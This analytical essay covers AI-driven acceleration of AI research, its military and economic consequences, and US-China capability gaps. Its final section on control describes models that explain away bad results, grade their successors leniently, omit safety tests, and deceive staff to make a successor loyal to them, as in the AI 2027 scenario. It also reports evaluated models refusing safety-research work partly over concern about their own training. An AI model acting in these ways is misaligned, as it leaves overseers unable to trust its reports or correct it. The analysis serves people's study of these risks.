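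The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harder test. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor. Six AI models then tried to speed up the training further, with budgets of up to $10,000, which would pay for the human labor needed for an improvement of about 4%. They made only small contributions. However, IFP reports that Anthropic's models now far outperform humans at speeding up model training when both have the same amount of time. The starting point may explain part of the difference, because the volunteers had already made the easy improvements. The models in METR's test were also older.

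METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most important measurement so far, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes the finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two years.

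*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Takeoff starts from roughly human-level research ability, so it had probably not begun, even though research was already faster.

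The figure of two is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

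Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, which weighs against any suspicion that the company wanted a dramatic result shortly before it sold shares to the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

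The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. An intelligence agency that tested only a foreign company's released models could therefore miss the acceleration.

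### From faster progress to faster researchers

If overall AI progress has doubled, the researchers behind it must have sped up by much more, because better methods supply only part of that progress and added training compute supplies the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, estimated the size of that speedup. Suppose that out of every 100 units of progress, methods used to supply 60 and added compute 40. If the total rises to 200 while compute still supplies 40, methods must supply 160, or about 2.7 times as much as before.

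Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a two- to threefold gain for this step. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. In that simple model, labor has to increase by the square of the gain, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easiest improvements have already been made. That would be equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work per calendar day.

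Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's trials found that developers' estimates of their speed-up can be unreliable. METR (2026) had also already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of its small sample and framing. The squaring also depends on how easily labor can replace chips, which is the subject of the compute-bottleneck dispute.

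Large amounts of new code are weak evidence too. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, also of METR, suggested that cheaper coding might let a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. A single measurement of a doubled pace can't show whether the pace will double again, but this one did change some forecasts. Paul Christiano, who made the main case for a slow takeoff in 2018, now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, records other revisions, including one by the AI Futures Project, but notes that many skeptics remain.

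### How quickly armed forces can use new technology

In its 2025 review of major American weapon programs, the Government Accountability Office found that the expected time from a program's formal start to its initial capability averaged almost 12 years. Budgeting is also slow. The armed services begin drafting a year's budget about two years before the money arrives. The president normally sends the request to Congress in February, and the fiscal year starts on October 1. Congress often fails to pass full-year funding by then, and the Pentagon generally can't start new programs under the temporary funding that follows.

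Congress can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2022 it passed $13.6 billion in aid related to Ukraine within three weeks of Russia's invasion. But factories didn't speed up as much. American production of 155-millimeter artillery shells rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 in 2025, less than a threefold increase in three years, even though manufacturers already knew how to make them.

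Drone development is quicker. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than two million drones in 2024, from an industry that barely existed two years earlier. When Russia finds a way to jam a drone, Ukrainian teams often change its software or radio frequencies within weeks. Russian teams adapt too, so a given change may not work for long. Ukraine has an advantage because its soldiers can call the manufacturer the day after a failure. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

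Office software can spread faster still. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, and more than a million people had used it about two months later. That is quick for any large organization, though trying a chatbot takes far less trust than relying on it for a campaign plan. Hegseth's order to make new commercial models available within 30 days of release may be achievable for this kind of software, but no similar deadline exists for delivering a destroyer.

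### A twelve-month takeoff

Suppose takeoff begins on January 1, 2027, and ends with superintelligence on December 31. On July 1, an American laboratory makes several discoveries with military uses and shares them with the Pentagon. If institutions work at the speeds just described, the results arrive roughly as follows.

| Use of a discovery made on July 1, 2027 | Approximate arrival |
|---|---|
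| Attacking or repairing a flaw in software | July 2027 |
| A better model for planning staff | August 2027 |
| New software for drones already in service | August or September 2027 |
| Ordinary budget money for a new program | October 2028 |
| A nearly threefold increase in shell production | Mid-2030 |
| A major new weapon | 2039 |

Cyber operations and planning software could change several times before takeoff ended, but warships take years to build. The Navy ordered its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and doesn't expect to receive it before 2028. If superintelligence arrived in December 2027, almost the same ships would be at sea as in January. Missile stocks would also be about the same, plus whatever the existing factories had made.

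Existing weapons could still become more effective. If a country has 1,000 missiles and half of them hit, targeting software that raises the hit rate to 75% adds as many hits as 500 more missiles would. A software update might deliver that improvement in a few weeks, while no factory could supply 500 missiles that quickly. But if a rival found a flaw in the missiles' guidance software, a large stockpile could suddenly become much less effective.

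The leading country could therefore disrupt its rival well before it could invade or blockade it. It could perhaps shut down ports and confuse air defenses, but it would have no additional ships to exploit the confusion. Staff might also spend much of the takeoff using planning software whose failures nobody had studied, because the Pentagon's common method for assessing its AI models isn't due until June 2027.

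AI could also speed up the slow processes. It might draft contracts, find unused factory capacity or design a weapon that is easier to build. The 12-year average is probably not fixed, since wartime governments have often built weapons much faster. But some delays are hard to remove in one year. IFP cites a Department of Energy review that found new electricity transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. Even if a president suspended the permit requirements, workers would still need time to put up the towers.

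Christiano's forecast is a more serious challenge to the planners. He expects that a system trained entirely inside a data center could be very hard for humans to compete with or control. If he is right, the AI's owner, or the AI itself, might gain decisive power without fielding any weapon, and the slow pace of shipbuilding would not protect anyone. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, who disagrees and argues that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government systems.

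Castagna's point is more persuasive for armies than for hacking, because a hacker's target is already connected to a network. The planners' slower timescale is therefore a reasonable guide to conventional war during a takeoff, but a poor one for cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control.

### The loop reaches the defense press

The US intelligence agencies did not mention AI that improves AI in the AI section of their March 2026 threat assessment. On November 19, Defense One covered the idea in its threats section, in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). Croxton reported that, according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. According to the article's summary, AI was speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop".

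Gettel (2026) argues in *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, that governments need to understand what could speed up or delay AI, partly to estimate when it will reach AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, says that until recently strategists could "chortle and snort as AI futurists were escorted out of the room", but that the next five years could be decisive.

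These articles are evidence that defense readers now encounter the safety researchers' forecasts, unlike a few years ago, but not that anyone has altered a budget. An official who took the headline's date seriously would have very little time to act, because the services had largely drafted their 2028 budgets by then and the money would not arrive until October 2027. The AI Futures Steering Committee's report, due in January, should give a better idea of whether officials have taken up the question.

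### Observations that would narrow the dispute

Repeating METR's study would be the most direct way to test whether the acceleration compounds. The year to October 2027 should produce roughly two years of progress at the old rate if Anthropic has only moved to a faster steady pace, and roughly four if the pace doubles again. A measurement in the spring could give an early indication, and a similar study at a second company would show whether Anthropic is unusual. The evaluators would have to count unreleased models and separate out the effect of added chips, as METR tried to do.

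Toner and colleagues propose other indicators. Some measure broad abilities, such as finishing long or messy tasks and learning new facts on the job. Others test AI on successive levels of research work, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to leading a whole research program. They knew of no tests for the top two levels, where progress might become visible only shortly before full automation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

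The remaining indicators come from inside the companies and include how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people check the AI's work, whether companies still hire junior engineers, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. These signs reflect real use but tend to appear late, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them secret. The expanding-pie scenario becomes more likely if researchers keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do, and hard to defend if they run out of such work and progress still speeds up.

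Each side would also have to state its predictions in advance, since both can explain away surprises afterwards. A skeptic could name the task that will hold AI back and the date by which this should be visible. Someone expecting an intelligence explosion could name the speed-up that should appear by then.

Defense ministries could collect their part of the evidence without any company's permission. They could record how many days pass between a model's release and its routine use in a unit, and between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair across the force. They could also test whether skill at AI research carries over to war. Each time a laboratory produces a model that is much better at AI research, officers could give it the same naval planning exercise as its predecessor, with no additional naval data. Experienced planners could then grade both plans without knowing which model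 produced each.

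## Whether a research lead becomes permanent

Even a very fast takeoff need not leave the first country permanently ahead, because its rival may speed up too. Strategists on both sides of this question have mostly argued from history, citing tanks, atomic bombs and stealth aircraft. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma instead put a speed-up that safety researchers had estimated into a mathematical model of two rival economies.

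Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, where no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the lead grows rather than on its size, so a country that is 5% richer than its rival may have a decisive economic advantage, while one that is five times as rich doesn't if its lead shrinks every year.

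### The three gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work AI adds to the leader's economy than to the follower's. The hardware gap, h, is how many more chips, data centers and power supplies the leader has for running its AI.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly. Under that assumption, if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person is x + z. If the leader has twice as much on both measures, its income per person is four times as high.

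Once any initial head start has worn off, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by:

- technology: λx·x + β·z
- deployment: λz·z + ρ·x
- hardware: λh·h + μ·(income gap)

The three λ terms describe how a gap changes if left alone. They are negative when the follower catches up by copying, hiring or building. A λx of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap in about five years. But λx can also be positive because of the research feedback loop, in which a leader with better AI may be able to improve its AI faster.

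The other terms connect the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much AI use grows as AI improves. μ is how much of a higher income goes into hardware. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, a further term limits deployment.

### How a lead can feed itself

Suppose AI research isn't self-reinforcing, so that λx is negative, and the leader has all the hardware it needs. Its lead still grows if

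βρ > λxλz.

A technology lead of 1 can sustain a deployment lead of ρ/|λz|, the level at which new adoption just balances the follower's catching up. That deployment lead can in turn sustain a technology lead of ρβ/(|λz||λx|). If this is greater than the original 1, the lead grows.

In a scenario Sytsma calls the "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and both λ terms are −0.25. A technology lead of 1 sustains a deployment lead of 0.4, which sustains a technology lead of only 0.08. The lead dies away because the product of β and ρ, 0.005, is less than the product of the λ terms, 0.0625. In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λ terms are −0.2. A technology lead of 1 sustains a deployment lead of 4.5, which sustains a technology lead of more than 20. The product of β and ρ is 0.81 and the product of the λ terms is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly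 and AI does nothing to improve itself.

A shortage of hardware breaks this loop, because better AI can't spread if there are no chips to run it on. But the leader can use its higher income to buy chips, run more AI on them, learn from that and become richer still. With fast investment, the lead grows by this route if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

A chip shortage might seem to help the follower, but here it protects the leader, which can afford to end its own shortage first.

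| Sytsma's scenario | βρ against λxλz | Lead with ample hardware | βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 and 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 and 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 and 0.02 | Grows |

In the "stable gap" row, the lead would keep growing if hardware were ample, but it shrinks when hardware is scarce. By the same equations, the shrinking lead takes about 30 years to halve, so a defense minister could reasonably call it permanent even though the two countries are mathematically converging.

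### How the takeoff estimate enters

Sytsma let λx range from −0.30, where the follower catches up quickly, to 0.50, where research is strongly self-reinforcing. Sytsma derived the upper figure from Eth and Davidson's work on software intelligence explosions, because no country has yet had self-reinforcing AI research to measure.

Their estimate is that software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma converts the speed-up, m, into a value for λx:

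λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Here s is the share of software progress that matters for technology in general, and θ is the share of the extra speed that remains a gap between the countries after the follower has copied what it can. Sytsma sets s at 0.5 and θ at 0.25. With m = 4, λx is about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The result depends heavily on θ. If only a twentieth of the extra speed stays with the leader, λx falls to about 0.1, and if half of it does, λx rises above 1. Sytsma cites evidence for the value of s but none for θ, so the model takes the amount of copying as given and doesn't predict it. That is a serious weakness, because the dispute over whether leads last or erode is largely about θ.

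The formula also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower automated its own research seven months later and then worked at the same speed, the leader would gain about 36% during those seven months, on Sytsma's numbers. After that, the gap would keep growing only if research were still accelerating, as in Davidson's example of one country outgrowing another.

Sytsma's use of the number has a further problem. A leader whose software improves four times as fast as its rival's gains a fixed amount each year, 0.53 in logarithms, or about 70%. But in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so the yearly gain rises as the gap widens. Leaving deployment aside, a leader that starts 65% ahead would reach a hundredfold technology lead in about eight years with the fixed gain, but in about four years in the model.

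A rising gain could still be right, and one would expect it if r, the return to research effort in the takeoff models, is above 1. But the formula doesn't include an estimate of r, because m only measures how much research speeds up when AI takes it over. A takeoff that starts at four times the old speed and then slows down therefore gets the same λx as one that starts at that speed and keeps accelerating.

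### What the 4,000 runs produced

Since most of the model's values are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run simulated 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

The leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's in 2,024 runs, about half of the total. The share was 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment, and 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. To go from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, a leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than its rival every year. At that point, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire output.

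In another 28% of runs, the lead was growing but had not become extreme. These leaders were on average only about 30% richer than their rivals after 20 years. In the remaining 21%, the follower was catching up.

Research was self-reinforcing in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Those 1,942 runs took about ten years on average to reach it. In a plainer summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that some took only three years, and that the median for the other 82 runs was about 14.5 years. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82, and the flywheel drove two. The flywheel is rare because a leader that deploys AI very widely soon runs short of chips, and its progress then depends on how many more it can buy.

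Sytsma then asked what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of two responses, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and limits its hardware. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12% of the runs with it. When it failed against self-reinforcing research, it delayed the hundredfold gap by about a year. Starting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small worked about a quarter of the time even against self-reinforcing research. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, and that governments that wait for certainty may act too late.

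The 12% depends as much on the chosen response as on how intelligence explosions work. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Since λx could be as high as 0.5, research in most of these runs was still self-reinforcing after the denial began. A follower that destroyed the leader's data centers would presumably have a larger effect.

It is also unclear who could carry out such a policy. Sytsma's examples include restrictions on advanced chips and their supply chains, which the United States and its allies mostly control as of 2026. If the United States leads, China needs other means, such as its dominance in refining rare earths or the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

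### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma describes these results as structural patterns, not forecasts, and warns against reading them as a 50% chance that somebody ends up a hundred times richer than everyone else. But Sytsma's own summary cites the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a hundredfold gap as evidence that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", a claim the figures don't support.

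Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. A positive λx means that research is self-reinforcing from the first day, and in the model it always makes the lead grow, whatever the other values are. Most of the runs therefore diverged because of the range Sytsma chose. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, only about 38% of the draws would have started with an intelligence explosion.

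The results are more useful when the runs are separated by whether λx was positive. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. Readers can combine these rates with their own view of how likely self-reinforcing research is.

| Reader's probability that research is self-reinforcing | Implied chance of a hundredfold gap in 20 years |
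|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 70% |

These figures still depend on all of Sytsma's other ranges, including values of β and ρ spread evenly from 0 to 1, for which Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent. But they show that someone who doubts AI research will become self-reinforcing can accept the whole model and still think a hundredfold gap very unlikely. The 82 runs support the weaker claim that such a gap could occur even without self-reinforcement.

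Self-reinforcement also never fades in the model. With λx at 0.5 for 20 years, a leader that began 65% ahead would end up ahead by a factor with nearly 4,800 digits. Sytsma only counts whether the lead in a run passes a hundredfold, so the size of this factor doesn't directly affect the results, but it is absurd enough to show that λx can't stay constant for that long. Takeoff modelers such as Davidson and Houlden let the returns to research fall as software approaches its limits.

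Suppose instead that λx is 0.5 for two years, and that software then gets close to its limits and the follower catches up at the normal rate of −0.14. The same leader goes from 65% ahead to about four times the follower's level, then falls back to 40% ahead ten years later. So an intelligence explosion can happen without leading to permanent dominance. What the leader does while it is far ahead might matter more than the final gap.

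Catching up may also get easier as the gap widens, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this would make the gap finite, although probably very large. But it need not be large, because its size depends on how much each unit of technology gap reduces λx, which nobody knows. If λx starts at 0.5 and each unit reduces it by 0.25, the gap stops growing at 2, which is about a sevenfold lead. If each unit reduces it by 0.1, the gap stops growing at 5, which is about a 150-fold lead.

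### How far rivals trail the frontier

By late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese models that anyone can download, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

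The measured size of a lead depends a good deal on the test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, the model was only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one public mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

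The private tests probably give the better answer, because a company can train its models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in public tests. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the rivalry, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models, the best of which are now Chinese, were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

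Estimates of how the gap has changed conflict. One analysis found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found almost the reverse: the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. The gap is hard to measure partly because companies release models only every few weeks or months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the next one below.

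Some published figures can't be compared with these. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. But if the leading model scores 100% and its rival scores 97%, the test may lack harder questions that would reveal a larger gap.

These numbers are limited evidence about λx. If λx had been 0.5 since 2023, with no other forces at work and the frontier moving at a steady pace, a seven-month lag would have grown to about 31 months in three years. The lag did not grow nearly that much. But people did nearly all of the research for most of this period, so a strong research feedback loop would not yet have shown up.

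A lag in months can also stay the same while the technology gap widens, as in Kokotajlo's argument about a soft takeoff. If the whole American frontier moves at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, it will make as much progress in seven months as it used to make in 14. If the lag then held at seven months through 2027, an official might be relieved even though the gap had doubled in Sytsma's terms.

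### Where the follower's progress comes from

A seven-month lag doesn't show how quickly China could advance alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States, including through smuggled chips, spying and distillation. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, but the division also matters if those companies speed up in private.

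Suppose half of a Chinese company's progress comes from studying American models that are on sale. If American companies keep their best automated researchers to themselves, that half would stop, or at least be limited to what the company can learn from the models still on sale. θ would rise even though no one in China had become less capable. Since 2023, American companies have sold most of their best models within months of building them, so the record from this period may understate how far a secretive leader could get ahead.

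There may soon be some evidence on whether a research lead becomes permanent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag stays near seven months despite these constraints, Chinese companies are doing more of the work themselves than their critics think.

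The hardware gap is much clearer than the model gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That ratio of about seven matches both Wang's estimate and the largest hardware lead that a head start could produce in Sytsma's simulations, a little over sevenfold after two years. Smuggling narrows the gap slightly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, but notes that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

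The hardware route may therefore deserve more attention than 80 runs out of 4,000 would suggest. American companies already have the chips, and Wang points out that they can earn far more revenue to spend on new ones. In the model, though, hardware makes a lead permanent only if using more AI also produces better AI. So far, a sevenfold advantage in computing power has come with a lead of only about seven months in models. This suggests that copying has been strong, or that extra chips add less to capability than the hardware route needs, or both.

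According to Sytsma's summary, the route could also favor China, which is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. A country that falls behind in research might still earn more from AI by using it widely in its factories and offices. China's plan for 90% of people and businesses to use AI by 2030 fits that approach better than it fits a race to automate research.

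### Whether income becomes military power

Sytsma's model covers income but not whether a decisive economic advantage would bring military dominance, which Sytsma says depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices.

The model's hundredfold gap in income per person would give the leader a large advantage in military spending. If the two countries had equal populations, and the leader spent 3% of its income on its armed forces while the follower spent 30%, the leader would still outspend the follower by ten to one. If the follower had four times as many people, roughly China's position relative to the United States, the ratio would fall to 2.5 to one. The follower would find it hard to sustain that level of spending, but it would still have some ability to defend itself.

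Nuclear weapons weaken the connection much more. The American economy is already hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, yet attacking North Korea would be extremely dangerous, partly because it has a small nuclear arsenal. It also has artillery within range of Seoul and is allied with China. Even a leader a hundred times as rich as its rival would face Fearon's objection that it couldn't realistically test its defenses against a nuclear attack.

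If a hundredfold gap takes ten years to open, the follower would also have years to see it coming and to build more missiles, look for allies or sabotage the leader's data centers. Like Davidson's example, the model leaves out war, and it has no alliances either. Even if its economics are right, somebody could fight to prevent the future it describes. Sytsma also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI throughout.

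A very rich leader could also get what it wants by offering third countries cheap AI, medicine and investment, and threatening to withdraw them. Over 20 years the follower might lose its allies, export markets and best scientists without a war, even though its nuclear deterrent still worked. This seems a more plausible result of a decisive economic advantage than conquest, and it falls well short of the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

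### Measurements that would help

The two most important numbers are λx and the θ inside it. As of September 2026, the public evidence on self-reinforcement was thin. In the interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, said that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. The most striking item was that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling every month. This suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but spending is an input, and λx depends on whether research output accelerates. METR's later measurement at Anthropic is better evidence, although it covers one company at one point in time.

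Denain also mentioned that laboratories could internally track the compute multiplier, which is how much computing power a new training method saves. This could be used to estimate θ. Suppose a leading laboratory's discoveries over a year let it train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, which is two doublings of efficiency, and a rival abroad achieves one doubling in the same year. The leader has then kept half of its progress to itself. The laboratory knows when it found each method, and outsiders can often work out when a rival began to use it. If the share that stays with the leader rises as AI takes over the research, leads are becoming harder to copy.

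Competition among American companies offers an earlier test of whether leads become permanent than competition with China does, because several of the companies have plenty of chips. If automated research makes leads permanent, the first company to automate should pull away from its American competitors before the United States pulls away from other countries. That had not happened by the autumn of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. If no competitor matched it for a year, that would be a warning sign, but records on this index have usually lasted much less time.

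The most useful way to measure the gap between countries would be to compare their models' capability on private tests every few months. Epoch AI already reports the gap for open models in both months and points. In 2026, they were four months and eight points behind on its index, and eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays the same in months but keeps growing in points, the leader is pulling away. As with METR's study, evaluators would need access to unreleased models to be sure.

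## Whether automated research can be kept under control

The first country to automate AI research gains little from its lead if it can't direct the AI it has built. Sytsma's model assumes that the leader stays in control for all 20 years. Other writers consider loss of control, but they mean quite different things by it.

### What each literature means by control

For armed forces, control mostly concerns weapons. A weapon is under control if it works reliably and a person with the proper authority decided to use it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Yuan Yun's proposal to let Chinese AI systems command air defenses, but not decide when a war starts, applies the same idea to higher-level decisions. Such rules suit a drone, because an officer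 can test it beforehand and refuse to launch it, but they don't cover an AI system that designs other AI systems in a company's data center, since that system never uses force and no commander has authority over it.

Strategists treat loss of control as something that could happen to a state. Mitre counts it among his five problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it as one reason a rival might sabotage an AI project. RAND's game theorists model it as a penalty that they subtract from what each country stands to gain.

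For safety researchers, control depends on whether the AI systems that carry out the research do what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. A clear chain of command doesn't ensure this, because a minister could have complete legal authority over a laboratory whose models misreport the results of their experiments. Rong and Hu's doubts in *PLA Daily* about supervising superintelligent AI are closer to this view than to the usual military one.

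### How one model could pass its flaws to the next

Automated research raises a special difficulty because the systems doing the work also help make their successors. An AI system may write the training code, produce examples for the next model to learn from, grade that model's answers and help design the tests it must pass. A flaw can get through at each of these steps.

A model could pass a flaw to its successor without anyone intending it. For example, a model might tend to explain away evidence that its results are wrong. It writes 10,000 worked solutions for its successor, and some of them contain the same kind of excuse. When it grades the successor's answers, it accepts excuses it would have made itself, so the training rewards them. It then helps write the safety tests and leaves out a test for this habit because it doesn't classify the habit as a problem.

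In a more pessimistic version of the argument, a model passes on its aims deliberately. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's fourth-generation system does most of the research on its successor and plans to make that successor loyal to it rather than to the company. The system therefore has a reason to mislead staff who ask it whether the successor is safe.

An accidental flaw can grow or shrink with each generation of models, depending on a multiplier like the one in the research feedback loop. Suppose a flaw affects 1% of a model's work, and copying and lenient grading raise that share by half with each generation. After five generations it affects 7.6%. If the company's checks also remove half of the flaw each time, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and after five generations the flaw affects about 0.24%. Fast research makes the checks harder. A company that trains a new model every year has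 months to study the last one, but one that trains a new model every two weeks has to leave most of the checking to AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that flaws would build up like this. Developers can compare each model with earlier ones, throw out suspect training data, use AI to look for flaws, and go back to an older system if a new one behaves badly. If automated research makes safety work ten times faster too, these checks might keep up. But it is easier to measure whether a model writes faster code than whether it is honest, so AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

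The deliberate version has another weakness, because a model that wanted a loyal successor would face the same problem as human researchers, who don't know how to give an AI system exactly the aims they want. It might even prefer to have no successor. British government evaluators gave four frontier models coding work on safety research for an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage it, and found no confirmed case. However, two of the models often refused the work, and one of their stated concerns was being involved in their own training. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but it still means the developers didn't fully control what their AI researchers would do.

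The accidental version is more convincing because it requires only imperfect models and companies' current practices. A deliberate attempt is less likely but would be much harder to stop, since ordinary quality checks aren't designed to withstand an opponent.

### A race with a shared cost

The race model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* includes none of this detail. They ask why two governments might both hurry when both would prefer to go slowly. Two mathematicians at RAND devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had.

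In the model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risks. Neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from an AI that nobody controls, from misuse and from conflict between great powers.

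A country whose rival holds back should accelerate if the better chance of finishing first is worth more than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives a country's expected payoff for one cost below 24 and one above it.

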